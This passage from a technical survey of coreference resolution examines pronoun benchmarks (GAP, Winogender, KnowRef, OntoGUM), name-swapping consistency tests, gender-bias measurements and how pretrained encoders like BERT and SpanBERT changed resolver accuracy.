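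In one GAP excerpt, Fujisawa joins Mari Motohashi's rink, moving back to Kitami "where she had spent her junior days". "She" and "Fujisawa" are both subjects, so the rule correctly picks Fujisawa without using any knowledge of curling or moving home.

On the test set, the rule scored 66.9 and the end-to-end model scored 64.0. A version of the rule that first looks for a name matching the title of the Wikipedia page scored 70.6. The comparison is not quite even, because the rule was written for pronouns known to be ambiguous and always picks a name, while the OntoNotes resolvers often left the pronoun unlinked. Still, the end-to-end model and the rule chose opposite names in only 325 of 2,000 development excerpts.

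The other rules show which cues the balancing had removed. The last column gives the score when a rule has to choose between just the two marked names, with no other people in the excerpt to confuse it:

| Rule | F1, any name in the excerpt | F1, two names only |
|---|---|---|
| Random name | 41.5 | 49.0 |
| Nearest name, counting words | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| Nearest name in the parse tree | 59.7 | 66.7 |
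| Parallelism | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Page title, then parallelism | 69.0 | 72.9 |

Distance in words was no longer a useful cue, since choosing the nearer of the two names did no better than choosing at random. Gender did not help either, because both names match the pronoun. But using grammatical position still raised scores by about 20 points, because the researchers had balanced the order of the names but not their roles in the sentence. Levesque and colleagues had written their schemas by hand to avoid such patterns.

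On the pair about Emma and Anna, the parallelism rule picks Emma both times and gets only one sentence right. GAP excerpts don't come in such pairs, so the rule keeps its advantage there. Emami and colleagues concluded that a system could avoid the need for knowledge on GAP without using gender or number.

Some GAP pronouns do need knowledge. The researchers analysed 2,201 development cases, found that all four resolvers failed on 328 of them, and sorted 75 of those failures by hand. In 28, the reader had to understand what people were doing to each other, as when Nancy tries to pull Hind down by the arm in an attempt to drop "her". Another 6 needed knowledge of a subject such as football. The rest depended on complicated syntax or on who the passage was about, or contained labelling errors.

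### How much of GAP's gender gap is bias

The rules that pick a random name or the nearest name don't use gender, yet they too did worse on GAP's feminine excerpts. Kocijan, Camburu and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *The Gap on GAP*, traced this to differences in the excerpts. Feminine excerpts contain 6.30 names on average and masculine ones 5.55. When the names are ranked by distance from the pronoun, nearest first, the correct name has an average rank of 2.32 in feminine excerpts and 1.86 in masculine ones.

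They corrected for this by weighting the test excerpts so that, for every number of names and every rank, the masculine and feminine excerpts carried equal weight. The nearest-name rule had been only 78% as accurate on feminine excerpts as on masculine ones, and the weighting raised this ratio to 100%. It barely changed the ratio for the trained resolvers, which stayed at 92% for the 2018 successor to the end-to-end model. The imbalance therefore explains the nearest-name rule's gap, but not why the trained resolvers did worse on feminine excerpts.

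Xie, Kocijan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-GAP*, compared each passage with a gender-swapped version of itself, using 1,002 passages from fiction. SpanBERT, a later resolver built on a pretrained language model, had been 5.3 points more accurate on GAP's masculine excerpts than on its feminine ones. On the swapped fiction the difference was 1.85 points. Part of that change could come from moving from Wikipedia to novels. But on the same novels without the swapped copies, SpanBERT was 3.19 points *better* on feminine pronouns, so the choice of passages can even reverse the apparent direction of a bias. Swapping genders and names in its training text cut the difference to 0.65 and its OntoNotes score only from 80.06 to 79.93. (Exchanging the two names in GAP's own training excerpts also evened out a model's scores, as Emami and colleagues found.)

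### Corrections to Winogender

*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) found that some Winogender pairs were not parallel, so grammatical position could also reveal the answer. In the first sentence of one pair, a counselor disclosed to a patient that "he" had to report certain issues. In the second, the patient disclosed to the counselor that "he" had a history of substance abuse. The answer changes from the counselor to the patient, but it is the subject of the sentence both times, so a program that always picks the subject gets both right.

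The set also had 89 templates with pronouns like "he", 27 with forms like "his" and only 4 with forms like "him", and did not distinguish between them. Gautam and colleagues wrote a corrected set of 1,440 sentences, with 120 templates for each form. Its paired sentences are identical up to the pronoun, and it includes the newer pronoun "xe" alongside "he", "she" and "they".

All nine models did worse on the revised test, by 10 points of F1 on average. Some of the drop comes from harder material rather than closed loopholes, since several models could hardly handle "xe". Every model also did worse on "him" and "her" as objects than on "he" and "she". The best model got both sentences of a pair right in only 51.4% of cases, where guessing would give 25%.

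The corrections cast more doubt on the 2018 accuracies than on the share of answers that changed with gender. That share comes from comparing each sentence with a copy that differs only in the pronoun, so a badly matched partner sentence can't distort it. The accuracies are less secure because a resolver may have got some answers right by favouring subjects. Gautam and colleagues did not rerun the three original resolvers, so nobody knows how many.

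Tests of SpanBERT found that its gender bias did not always follow stereotypes about men's and women's jobs. The smaller model linked "them" to "manager" too readily and "their" to "manager" too rarely. It also favoured "she" for "machinist", while the larger version, trained on the same data, favoured "she" for "hairdresser" and "painter". Newer models also show gender bias. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) reports that the language model Gemma-2-9B leans strongly towards male pronouns on WinoBias, though *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) suggests that this test may have been in modern models' training data.

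## KnowRef and the name-swapping test, 2019

GAP used real text, but many of its answers could still be guessed from grammatical position. The Winograd schemas ruled out that cue, but experts had to write them by hand. In July 2019, Emami and colleagues presented KnowRef, a set of 8,724 sentences. A program collected sentences from the web in which gender shows who a pronoun refers to, then changed a name in each so that it no longer does. On the test set, resolvers trained on OntoNotes scored between 49% and 60%. Guessing gives 50%, and people scored 92%.

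The researchers also swapped the two names in each sentence to see whether a system's answer followed the situation or the name. Swapping detects dependence on names but not on position, so it can't support everything they concluded from it.

### Building the corpus

On Microsoft's research website, Emami and colleagues explain the idea with a sentence in which firemen arrive after the police "because they were coming from so far away". Resolving "they" requires knowing that people who travel farther arrive later. If "the police" becomes "the police officer", only the firemen are plural, so "they" must refer to them. KnowRef does the reverse, starting with sentences whose pronouns are easy to resolve and removing clues like this one.

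The text came from the 2018 English Wikipedia, film and television subtitles, and Reddit comments from 2006 to 2018. A program kept a sentence only if it passed these filters:

1. It has between 9 and 33 words, and no formulas.
2. It has a single connective, such as "but", "because" or a comma, with a pronoun after it and none before it. A pronoun before the connective often means that the sentence depends on earlier text.
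3. It has exactly two noun phrases before the connective, and neither occurs again afterwards. If one did, the pronoun would probably refer to the other.
4. Both noun phrases refer to people.

About 100,000 sentences passed the first three filters, including about 70,000 from Reddit. For the training set, the researchers kept the 7,455 Reddit sentences in which the two people had names of different genders, according to a list of 40,000 names.

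In one of the paper's examples, Warren tries to apologize to Rose, "but she refuses to accept". Only Rose fits "she", so a program can label her as the answer without any knowledge of apologies. The program then changes "Warren" to "Wanda". Now both candidates are women, and resolving "she" requires knowing that the person who receives an apology is the one who accepts or refuses it. An annotator checked 100 of the training sentences and found that the inferred label was right in 86 and wrong in 11, and that neither name fitted better in the other 3.

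The test sentences came from Wikipedia and subtitles, so that a model could not benefit from having learned the style of Reddit. After the program had changed the names, six people read 2,000 of these sentences and chose the name the pronoun referred to, or answered "neither" or "unclear". The researchers kept the 1,269 sentences on which at least five of the six chose the same name. The first name is the right answer in 50.7% of them, so a rule that always picks the first name does barely better than guessing.

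Swapping names makes some sentences less natural. Someone writing about Warren and Rose could use "she" because only one of them was a woman. If the sentence had been about Wanda and Rose, the writer might have repeated the name. This may be one reason more than a third of the 2,000 sentences failed the agreement check. Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, place sentences altered this way somewhere between attested and constructed ones.

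### What the accuracy figures leave out

Emami and colleagues tested five resolvers trained or tuned on OntoNotes. The four older ones were Stanford's rule-based system, Clark and Manning's 2015 and 2016 systems (the 2016 one is deep-coref), and cort. The fifth was the 2018 successor to the end-to-end model, which they also retrained on KnowRef alone and on KnowRef and OntoNotes together.

They added a model built only for this task from BERT, a neural network that had already learned from books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. Their program makes two copies of the sentence, with the pronoun replaced by one name in each. BERT scores each copy, and the program turns the two scores into probabilities with the same kind of formula as Durrett and Klein's model. This model always picks one of the two names. An ordinary resolver builds clusters instead, so it can also link the pronoun to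 neither name, or to both (which happened in at most 1% of sentences). The paper's accuracy leaves those cases out:

accuracy = right / (right + wrong)

For the 2018 model trained on OntoNotes, this is 35 / (35 + 23), or 60%. The other 42% of the sentences, in which the model linked the pronoun to neither name, do not count. (The shares are rounded, so they do not always add up to 100.) The last column below counts half of the unlinked pronouns as right, as if the system had guessed:

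| System | Right | Wrong | Neither name | Published accuracy | Accuracy with guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford rules | 45% | 43% | 12% | 52% | 51% |
| Clark and Manning (2015) | 45% | 45% | 9% | 50% | 50% |
| deep-coref | 45% | 46% | 9% | 49% | 50% |
| cort | 47% | 41% | 12% | 54% | 53% |
| 2018 model, OntoNotes | 35% | 23% | 42% | 60% | 56% |
| 2018 model, KnowRef | 43% | 31% | 26% | 58% | 56% |
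| 2018 model, both | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% | 62% |
| BERT, KnowRef | 61% | 39% | 0% | 61% | 61% |

The 2018 model had the highest published accuracy of the five OntoNotes resolvers but the fewest correct answers. When guesses are filled in for unanswered questions, it is still more accurate than the older resolvers, but its lead over cort falls from six points to three. Its lead over BERT after training on both corpora falls from four points to about one.

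The human figure of 92% comes from six native speakers who answered 100 of the sentences. The margin of error is about five points either way, and the test contains only sentences on which people had already agreed. Even so, the gap between people and every system in the table is far too large to be sampling error.

### Why the model left 42% of the pronouns unlinked

Every KnowRef pronoun has an antecedent, so "no antecedent" is always the wrong answer. Webster and colleagues had also found on GAP that resolvers trained on OntoNotes were conservative and missed many links, although personal pronouns nearly always refer back to something. They suggested that such systems are tuned to resolve names rather than ambiguous pronouns.

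The way the 2018 model chooses an antecedent may be part of the reason. Suppose that, for "she" in "Emma thanked Anna because she had helped", it gives Emma a probability of 0.3, Anna 0.3 and "no antecedent" 0.4. The model makes no link because "no antecedent" has the highest single probability, even though the two women together have 0.6. In a typical OntoNotes sentence, gender or distance would shift most of that 0.6 to one candidate, and the model would link the pronoun to her. If such even splits are common, the model abstains most on the pronouns that surface cues can't settle. Emami and colleagues did not publish the model's probabilities, so this explanation is a guess.

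The test's format may also have mattered. Each KnowRef item is one sentence, while the average OntoNotes training document has 454 words. OntoNotes doesn't label people who are mentioned only once in a document, so the model had often seen names that appeared once and had no label.

Retraining shows that much of the model's caution about linking pronouns came from OntoNotes. When it was trained on KnowRef alone, the share of unlinked pronouns fell from 42% to 26%. Right and wrong answers each rose by 8 points, so the model had learned to answer more often but not more accurately. With both corpora, right answers rose by 17 points and wrong ones by only 5. This is a larger improvement than the rise in published accuracy from 60% to 65% suggests, and the best sign in the table that the model could learn something useful from sentences like those in KnowRef. The researchers concluded that OntoNotes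 may contain too few of them.

In *Understanding Mention Detector-Linker Interaction in Neural Coreference Resolution*, Wu and Gardner (2020) found that this family of models was generally weak at deciding whether a mention has an antecedent at all. They also found that most of the errors left after that decision involved pronouns. The standard scores made it easy to overlook a missing link to a name. *Named Person Coreference in English News* (2018) points out that these scores reward a system for linking "she" to "the student" even if it never connects either to the student's name.

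Abstaining can be sensible, since a program that extracts facts from news may do less harm by leaving a pronoun unresolved than by linking it to the wrong person. But this resolver was wrong on 40% of the pronouns it linked to one of the names, so its abstentions did little to separate the hard sentences from the easy ones.

A later result suggests that training on OntoNotes doesn't by itself prevent a system from resolving such pronouns. Porada and Cheung tested Maverick, a 2024 resolver trained on OntoNotes, on KnowRef-60K, a larger successor to KnowRef. When it had to choose between the two candidates in each test sentence, it got 87% right. Maverick's developers fine-tuned all of DeBERTa-v3, a pretrained language model, on OntoNotes, while the 2018 model only took its word vectors from an earlier language model, ELMo.

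### Swapping the names

The researchers next made a copy of each test sentence with the names swapped. In one sentence, Alex tells Paulo something, "but he does not believe him", so "he" refers to Paulo. In the copy, Paulo tells Alex, so "he" refers to Alex. *Consistency* is the share of sentences in which the system's chosen name changes after the swap. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (Trichelair, Emami and colleagues, 2018) introduced the measure and applied it to the Winograd schemas.

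| System | Consistency |
|---|---|
| Stanford rules | 0% |
| Clark and Manning (2015) | 76% |
| deep-coref | 66% |
| cort | 78% |
| 2018 model, OntoNotes | 62% |
| 2018 model, KnowRef | 66% |
| 2018 model, both | 67% |
| BERT, KnowRef | 69% |

A program that guessed at random on each sentence would change its answer half the time and score 50%, while a system that always followed the situation would score 100%. A score of 62% is therefore closer to guessing than it looks.

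Emami and colleagues explain the 0% by the table of likely genders, which gives every name a masculine and a feminine score. If the pronoun is "his", they write, the system will probably choose the name with the higher masculine score, wherever it is in the sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the published Stanford rules, which use gender to rule out candidates and then take the first one that agrees. A program that followed those rules would change its answer after nearly every swap. It could score 0% only if the gender table ruled out one of the two names in every sentence it answered. The paper doesn't discuss this conflict, so the figure is weak evidence about how the system chose its answers.

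The 2018 model's figures also need careful interpretation, because the paper does not define consistency for pronouns that the model leaves unlinked. If the model left the same 42% unlinked before and after the names were swapped, and each counted as unchanged, consistency could not exceed 58%, but the published figure is 62%. Either the researchers excluded those pronouns, or the model linked some of them after the swap.

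Names influence a resolver's output. Subramanian and Roth also found this when they gave people in OntoNotes new surnames, and *What's in a Name?* (2020) repeated the experiment on a later model. When Arianna Huffington was renamed Sydnie Rabau throughout a document, the model lost her entire cluster. When Chris Hill was renamed Sam Rusnock, it linked the new name to "Speaker Gingrich".

### Emma and Anna under two tests

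To see what consistency can detect, take two rules that pay no attention to what happens in the sentence. One always answers "Anna", and the other always picks the first name. These are their answers to the two sentences about thanking and to the swapped copies:

| Sentence | Right answer | Always "Anna" | Always the first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma thanked Anna because she had helped. | Anna | Anna, right | Emma, wrong |
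| Anna thanked Emma because she had helped. | Emma | Anna, wrong | Anna, wrong |
| Emma thanked Anna because she was grateful. | Emma | Anna, wrong | Emma, right |
| Anna thanked Emma because she was grateful. | Anna | Anna, right | Anna, right |

Name swapping compares the first row with the second, and the third with the fourth. The rule that always answers "Anna" never changes its answer, so its consistency is 0% and the test catches it. The rule that always picks the first name changes its answer every time, so its consistency is 100%, even though it uses no context and gets half of the four sentences right.

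This is because swapping the names doesn't change the position of the correct answer. Whoever gives thanks still comes first in the sentence. A rule based on position is therefore right on both versions or wrong on both, and consistency treats these outcomes the same.

A Winograd schema compares the first row with the third, where both rules get one of the two sentences wrong. A schema pair therefore detects dependence on either names or position, but it can't show which one caused a failure. Swapping the names can, and a program can do it for all 1,269 KnowRef sentences, whereas a person would have to write a new ending for each sentence to make its schema partner.

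Both rules still score 50% when schema sentences are scored one at a time. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, proposed giving a point only when a system gets both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the rules' score to zero and a coin toss's to 25%. They would score swapped copies the same way. If a system had to get all four sentences in the table right to earn a point, guessing would succeed one time in sixteen.

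Results on the corrected Winogender sentences suggest that scoring both sentences of a pair together can make a large difference. Gautam and colleagues tested two strong OntoNotes-trained resolvers, LingMess and CAW-coref, which got both sentences right only 33% and 35% of the time. The smaller SpanBERT did so 24% of the time, just under chance. Its overall scores were reasonable, so Gautam and colleagues suspected that it was linking the pronoun to the same candidate however the sentence ended.

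Even then, a system could pass all four by word association alone, as it could the original pair. It would at least be using the ending of the sentence, unlike either rule in the table.

### Accuracy and consistency together

Emami and colleagues took the trained systems' higher consistency as proof that their answers partly rely on context, but choosing by position alone can also produce high consistency. Accuracy is needed too, and the two figures together allow an estimate of how often a system followed the situation.

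There are only two names, and the right one changes with the swap. If a system changes its answer, it is therefore right on both copies or wrong on both. If it keeps the same name, it is right on exactly one. So, assuming that the system is about as accurate on the swapped copies as on the originals,

both right = accuracy − (100 − consistency) / 2

For BERT this gives 61 − 15.5, or 45.5%. It is right on one copy in 31% of the sentences, and wrong on both in the remaining 23.5%. The estimates for the older resolvers are rougher, because those systems left about a tenth of the pronouns unlinked:

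| System | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Clark and Manning (2015) | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| deep-coref | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| cort | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| BERT, KnowRef | 45.5% | 31% | 23.5% |

Clark and Manning's 2015 system was right in only half of its consistent answers, the same as a rule that always picks the first name. A system that followed the situation would have got most of them right. Cort, which had the highest consistency of all, was not much better. These systems most likely chose mainly by grammatical position or distance, the cues that remained when the two names matched in gender and number. BERT was less consistent than either, but about two thirds of its consistent answers were right, so it was probably using context more than they were.

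The paper gives an example of each outcome for BERT. The model correctly resolved "her" in a sentence where Kara is in love with Tanya but too shy to tell her, and did so again when the names were swapped. It was wrong both times on a sentence in which Peter does not realise how old Henry is "until he sees his daughter". The researchers report on the website that BERT does choose Peter if Henry is changed to Harriet, so it needed the gender cue to resolve the pronoun.

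In the third sentence, "Poulidor was no match for Merckx, although he offered much resistance", BERT correctly chose Poulidor, but it chose Poulidor again after the names were swapped, when the right answer was Merckx. Both men were real racing cyclists, and Merckx was much more successful. A system that had read about them might have had a reason to treat the names differently, and that knowledge would have misled it after the swap. Most KnowRef sentences use names like Alex and Paulo, which carry no such information, so choosing by name is an error.

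### Training on swapped sentences

The researchers also added a swapped copy of every KnowRef training sentence to the training data, a method they call antecedent switching. If "Jane" is the right answer in one sentence, it is the wrong answer in the copy, so a model can't lower its error by preferring a name.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
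|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, KnowRef | 61% | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| 2018 model, KnowRef | 58% | 61% | 66% | 71% |
| 2018 model, both corpora | 65% | 66% | 67% | 75% |

BERT's accuracy rose by 10 points, far more than chance would explain on 1,269 sentences. The 2018 model's accuracy rose by only 1 and 3 points, which could be noise. Its consistency rose by 5 and 8 points, so it became less dependent on names but hardly improved at finding the answer.

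By the formula above, the share of sentences that BERT got right in only one version, original or swapped, fell from 31% to 11%. The share it got right in both rose from 45.5% to 65.5%, and the share it got wrong in both stayed at 23.5%. If BERT had merely switched from following a name to following a position, about half of the 20-point drop would have gone to sentences it got wrong in both versions. On this estimate, all of it went to sentences it got right in both, which suggests that BERT already had some grasp of those situations and that the names had been getting in the way. The swapped copies did not help with the sentences it consistently got wrong. These are net figures, and they would shift by a few points if BERT had at first done worse on the copies than on the originals.

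A flaw in the training data could account for part of BERT's gain. In the procedure the paper describes, the program replaces the name that does not fit the pronoun, so the new name is always the wrong answer. When James and Jessica are the candidates for "she", "James" becomes "Jane", and the answer is Jessica. If the new names came from a narrower list than the names people on Reddit write about, a model could learn to avoid them. It would then lose points on test sentences that do not follow this pattern, such as one in which Vanessa, the right answer, became Alex and "she" became "he". Training on the swapped copies would remove this habit, because each name is right once and wrong once in them. Emami and colleagues did not test for this. If it happened, the improvement would still be real, but some of it would come from repairing a fault that KnowRef itself introduced.

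The method also worked on GAP. Trained on its excerpts, BERT scored an F1 of 69.2 without swapped copies and 71.1 with them. The rule that looks for the page title and then for a parallel position scored 70.6, so BERT beat it only with the swapped copies, by half a point. The swapped copies also moved the ratio of BERT's feminine score to its masculine score from 1.02 to 1.00.

### Do the models under-use context?

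The paper mainly concludes that current models often fail to capture context and instead rely on the gender or number of the candidates. The claim about context is well supported for the resolvers of the time, since people could answer these sentences from context, while four of the five OntoNotes resolvers scored at or close to chance. BERT provides even better evidence, because its accuracy improved when training on the swapped copies gave it less reason to use the names.

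Both candidates in a KnowRef sentence have the same gender and number, so these cues can't decide between them, except where a gender table or a word vector makes one woman's name more strongly feminine than the other's. If a model chooses by name, it still picks the same name after the two are swapped. Only 22% of cort's answers and 24% of those from Clark and Manning's 2015 system stayed the same, so names settled at most about a quarter of their decisions. Position is a more likely explanation for most of the rest. KnowRef could have tested this directly by giving each sentence a second ending that reversed the answer.

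KnowRef scores rose later in 2019, when RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, got 85.6% of the test sentences right after training on other sentences modelled on Winograd schemas, but not on KnowRef itself (*WinoGrande*, 2019). Some of that success may have come from having read the sentences before. Emami, Trischler and colleagues found in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks* (2020) that almost every KnowRef test sentence closely matches one in Wikipedia, which was part of the text that both networks had learned from. The names in the original Wikipedia sentences still had different genders, so the answer was plain.

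## Pretrained encoders and text from other genres, 2019–2024

Resolvers trained only on OntoNotes also improved after 2018, because their builders replaced fixed word vectors with encoders pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. The best CoNLL score rose from 67 in 2017 to 80 in 2019 and 83 in 2023, and accuracy on pronouns rose too. But these resolvers lose 13 to 15 points on other text, even when its annotation follows the OntoNotes guidelines. The losses are often larger when the guidelines differ, and then it is hard to tell whether they come from shortcuts or from differences in definitions.

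### From word vectors to encoders

The 2017 end-to-end model started from static vectors, in which a word has the same vector in every sentence, so it had to learn the effect of context from OntoNotes. A *pretrained encoder* is a network that has learned, before it sees any coreference labels, to give each word a vector that reflects the words around it. It can learn the connection between thanking and gratitude during pretraining, instead of having to learn it from OntoNotes.

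The 2018 successor to the end-to-end model added ELMo vectors. Lu and Ng (2020), in *Conundrums in Entity Coreference Resolution*, ran that model with and without them. It scored 73.0 with ELMo and 68.1 with static vectors alone.

Joshi, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *BERT for Coreference Resolution*, then replaced the LSTM and the static vectors with BERT. BERT had been pretrained on passages of about 512 word pieces (words or parts of words), whereas ELMo had been pretrained on single sentences. Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, so training on OntoNotes adjusted the whole encoder along with the small networks that score spans and links. They kept the same method of scoring links. SpanBERT, a variant from the same year, was pretrained to fill in whole missing spans.

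| Year | Resolver | Encoder or word vectors | OntoNotes test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | deep-coref | Static vectors | 65.7 |
| 2017 | End-to-end | Static vectors | 67.2 |
| 2018 | Successor to the end-to-end model | ELMo | 73.0 |
| 2019 | The same design | BERT-base | 73.9 |
| 2019 | The same design | BERT-large | 76.9 |
| 2019 | The same design | SpanBERT-large | 79.6 |
| 2022 | LingMess | Longformer-large | 80.9 |
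| 2023 | LinkAppend | mT5, 13 billion parameters | 83.3 |

(Longformer is an encoder for long documents. The LingMess figure comes from a later retraining.)

BERT-base, the smaller version, raised the CoNLL score on OntoNotes by only 0.9 points. On GAP, it raised the F1 score from 73.5 to 82.8, removing about a third of the errors on ambiguous pronouns. BERT-large reached 85.0. A team looking only at the CoNLL score would have seen little reason to use the smaller model.

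The 2018 model barely beat the best simple rule for GAP, which uses only page titles and grammatical position. BERT-large beats that rule by a wide margin, so it must be using more than those two cues. Familiar text may also have helped it, since GAP's excerpts and part of BERT's training text both come from Wikipedia.

### Which errors fell

Joshi and colleagues sorted the wrong clusters in 15 OntoNotes development documents by hand. BERT-base made 93 errors and BERT-large made 74:

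| Type of error | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing related things | 12 | 7 |
| Missing or wrong word matches | 15 | 9 |
| Pronouns | 17 | 13 |
| Same thing in different words | 14 | 12 |
| Conversation | 18 | 16 |
| Other | 17 | 17 |

The largest relative drop was in errors that merge related but distinct entities, as when static vectors led the end-to-end model to link flight attendants to pilots. BERT-base merged an aquarium's Ocean Theater with its Marine Life Center, and BERT-large was better at separating such entities. Linking "the Royals" to "Prince Charles and his wife Camilla" remained hard, as did resolving references in conversations, where a resolver has to follow who is speaking. The counts are small, and a difference of four pronoun errors could be chance.

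BERT-large also did worse on long documents, scoring 84.5 on documents of up to 128 tokens and 72.8 on those with more than 1,152. It processed long documents in separate segments, so its vector for a pronoun at the start of a segment did not reflect the preceding text.

Lu and Ng made a larger comparison. They split the OntoNotes mentions into 13 classes and compared the 2018 ELMo model with SpanBERT-large. The accuracies below cover only mentions that the resolver had found:

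| Mention | Share of all mentions | ELMo | SpanBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, exact match with an earlier mention | 14.0% | 95.3% | 95.2% |
| Name, no word in common with one | 1.9% | 56.6% | 73.6% |
| Noun phrase, exact match | 3.7% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Noun phrase, no word in common | 3.3% | 58.6% | 78.4% |
| "I", "you" and similar | 16.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% |
| "He", "she" and similar | 10.7% | 91.6% | 95.9% |
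| "It", "they" and similar | 13.8% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Other pronouns with an antecedent | 2.2% | 57.0% | 69.1% |
| Pronouns without an antecedent | 1.8% | 65.9% | 69.6% |

The hardest classes of mentions improved most. Durrett and Klein's 2013 model resolved only 7.9% of names and noun phrases whose head word was new. SpanBERT-large found about 70% of the mentions that shared no word with an earlier one and resolved roughly three quarters of those, or about half of the total. The two studies define their classes slightly differently, but that difference is far too small to explain the improvement.

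SpanBERT-large's accuracy of 95.9% on "he" and "she" gives a rough idea of how rare pronouns that need knowledge are in OntoNotes. If the model could only guess between two candidates for such pronouns, and made no other errors on "he" and "she", they would make up about 8% of the class, or some 170 in the test documents. There could be more if it did better than guessing, and there would be fewer if some errors had other causes. This supports Rahman and Ng's suspicion that standard corpora contain too few of these pronouns to affect the score.

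Lu and Ng also gave each resolver one kind of perfect information at a time. Correct entity types (person, organisation, place and so on) raised the ELMo model's score by 3.7 points but SpanBERT-large's by only 1.8, probably because SpanBERT-large had already learned much of this information. True mention boundaries helped SpanBERT-large far more, raising its score from 79.6 to 91.9. Much of the remaining room for improvement on OntoNotes is therefore in finding mentions.

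### Scrambled training text

To find out which words the resolvers learn from, Lu and Ng altered the training documents, retrained the models and scored them on the normal test documents. In one version they spelled names backwards, so that Mr. Smith became Mr. Htims. In others they replaced every name with one of a different type, such as a person's name with a city's, or replaced each verb throughout the corpus with another verb.

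| Change to the training documents | ELMo | SpanBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 79.6 |
| Names spelled backwards | 46.2 | 65.7 |
| Names replaced by names of another type | 58.8 | 72.7 |
| Nouns in annotated mentions spelled backwards | 57.4 | 70.7 |
| Verbs replaced by other verbs | 67.2 | 77.0 |
| Adjectives and adverbs replaced by others | 70.1 | 76.3 |

Scrambling the names lowered SpanBERT-large's performance about half as much as the ELMo model's, so the newer resolver relied less on names it had seen in training. Lu and Ng concluded that both resolvers rely more on the mentions than on their context.

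The verb result matters most for pronouns that need knowledge. If "thank" is replaced by "acquire" throughout the training text, a model can't learn from that text that people thank those who have helped them. Yet SpanBERT-large lost only 2.6 points. It may have kept its knowledge of verbs from pretraining, but the small loss means that a resolver has little need to learn what verbs mean, or to use what it already knows about them, to score well on OntoNotes. Lu and Ng did not report this experiment separately for pronouns.

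The large losses from backward spelling are less convincing. The 2018 model had lost only 1.1 points when Subramanian and Roth put unfamiliar but real names into the test documents. Backward spelling also adds an artificial clue to the training text, because Lu and Ng reversed only the common nouns in annotated mentions. A model could learn that a nonsense noun is always part of a mention and then miss ordinary nouns in the test documents. Mention detection did fall sharply in these experiments.

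In some tasks, matching words is nearly all there is to do. Alkan, Grezes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Lexical and Contextual Coreference Resolution Systems Degrade Differently under Mention Noise?*, grouped names of software across scientific papers, a task without pronouns. A program that compared only spelling scored 0.95, and one that used vectors for the name and its document scored 0.96. The researchers then damaged all the mentions in the training data. When they shifted the boundaries, for example from "MATLAB" to "MATLAB for", the spelling program fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and the vector program only from 0.82 to 0.75. When they replaced each name with another one, both fell below 0.2. The vectors tolerated small changes in wording, but the context could not make up for a wrong name. (The document vectors came from sentences that contained the altered names, so this was a weak test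 of context.)

### OntoGUM: the same guidelines, twelve genres

Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes (2021) built OntoGUM, a broader test than WikiCoref, from GUM, an existing corpus at Georgetown University. OntoGUM has 168 documents and about 150,000 words in 12 genres, including vlogs, fiction, Reddit posts, travel guides, textbooks and how-to articles.

GUM marks more kinds of coreference than OntoNotes, so a program could convert it to the OntoNotes scheme by removing links. *Anatomy of OntoGUM* (2021) describes the steps. In one story, a man goes home with Rachel Rook to meet her parents, who live on "a farm several miles outside of town". GUM links "home" to the farm, but OntoNotes does not let a phrase starting with "a" refer back to an earlier mention, so the program splits the cluster, starting a new one at "a farm". It also removes links like the one between "he" and "the teacher" in "he is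 the teacher", then drops anything mentioned only once.

Three annotators, one of them from the original OntoNotes project, checked the conversion by annotating three documents from scratch. Their annotations agreed with the program's at a CoNLL score of about 92. The program made 8 errors in 371 mentions, too few to matter much.

SpanBERT-large scored 79.6 on OntoNotes and 64.6 on OntoGUM. Its precision in finding mentions fell only from 89.1 to 85.4, but its recall fell from 86.5 to 69.2. The model mostly failed by missing mentions, and therefore their links.

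Scores varied by genre, and Zhu and colleagues suspected that pronouns were part of the reason:

| Genre | Pronouns among mentions | SpanBERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Vlogs | 66% | 73.3 |
| Interviews | 45% | 68.2 |
| Conversation | 61% | 68.0 |
| Fiction | 61% | 64.8 |
| Reddit | 55% | 61.7 |
| News | 19% | 60.6 |
| How-to articles | 47% | 57.4 |
| Textbooks | 34% | 55.5 |

The resolver did badly on news, although OntoNotes is full of it, and best on vlogs, although OntoNotes has none. Across all 12 genres, the rank correlation between the share of pronouns and the score is only about 0.5, which could be chance with so few genres. Vlogs and textbooks have only five documents each in the whole corpus. The resolver received the true speaker names for conversations, interviews and fiction, which makes "I" and "you" easy, so high scores in these genres don't show that it could choose between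 two plausible candidates. In one vlog, a radiologist talks about "crushing ultrasounds" all day and later says "I think they're cough drops" about something bought on holiday. The resolver linked "they" to the ultrasounds.

Zhu and colleagues concluded that pretrained encoders had not overcome the overfitting that Moosavi and Strube had found. That conclusion is less certain because the Stanford rules, which can't have memorised word pairs, scored 57.8 on OntoNotes but only 39.7 on OntoGUM, a larger drop than SpanBERT's. The rules depend on other programs, such as a name recogniser, that were trained mainly on news, and some OntoGUM text may be harder. The rules' score had dropped far less on WikiCoref, so the neural models' losses there are better evidence of memorisation.

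### Training on several corpora

Training a resolver on several corpora might keep it from relying on patterns specific to one. Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021) tried this in *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution* with a resolver built on Longformer-large. They trained it on OntoNotes, LitBank (excerpts from novels) and PreCo (texts from English reading exams), separately and then together. They tested it on three held-out corpora (television dialogue, WikiCoref and quiz questions), as well as on GAP and 271 questions from the Winograd Schema Challenge.

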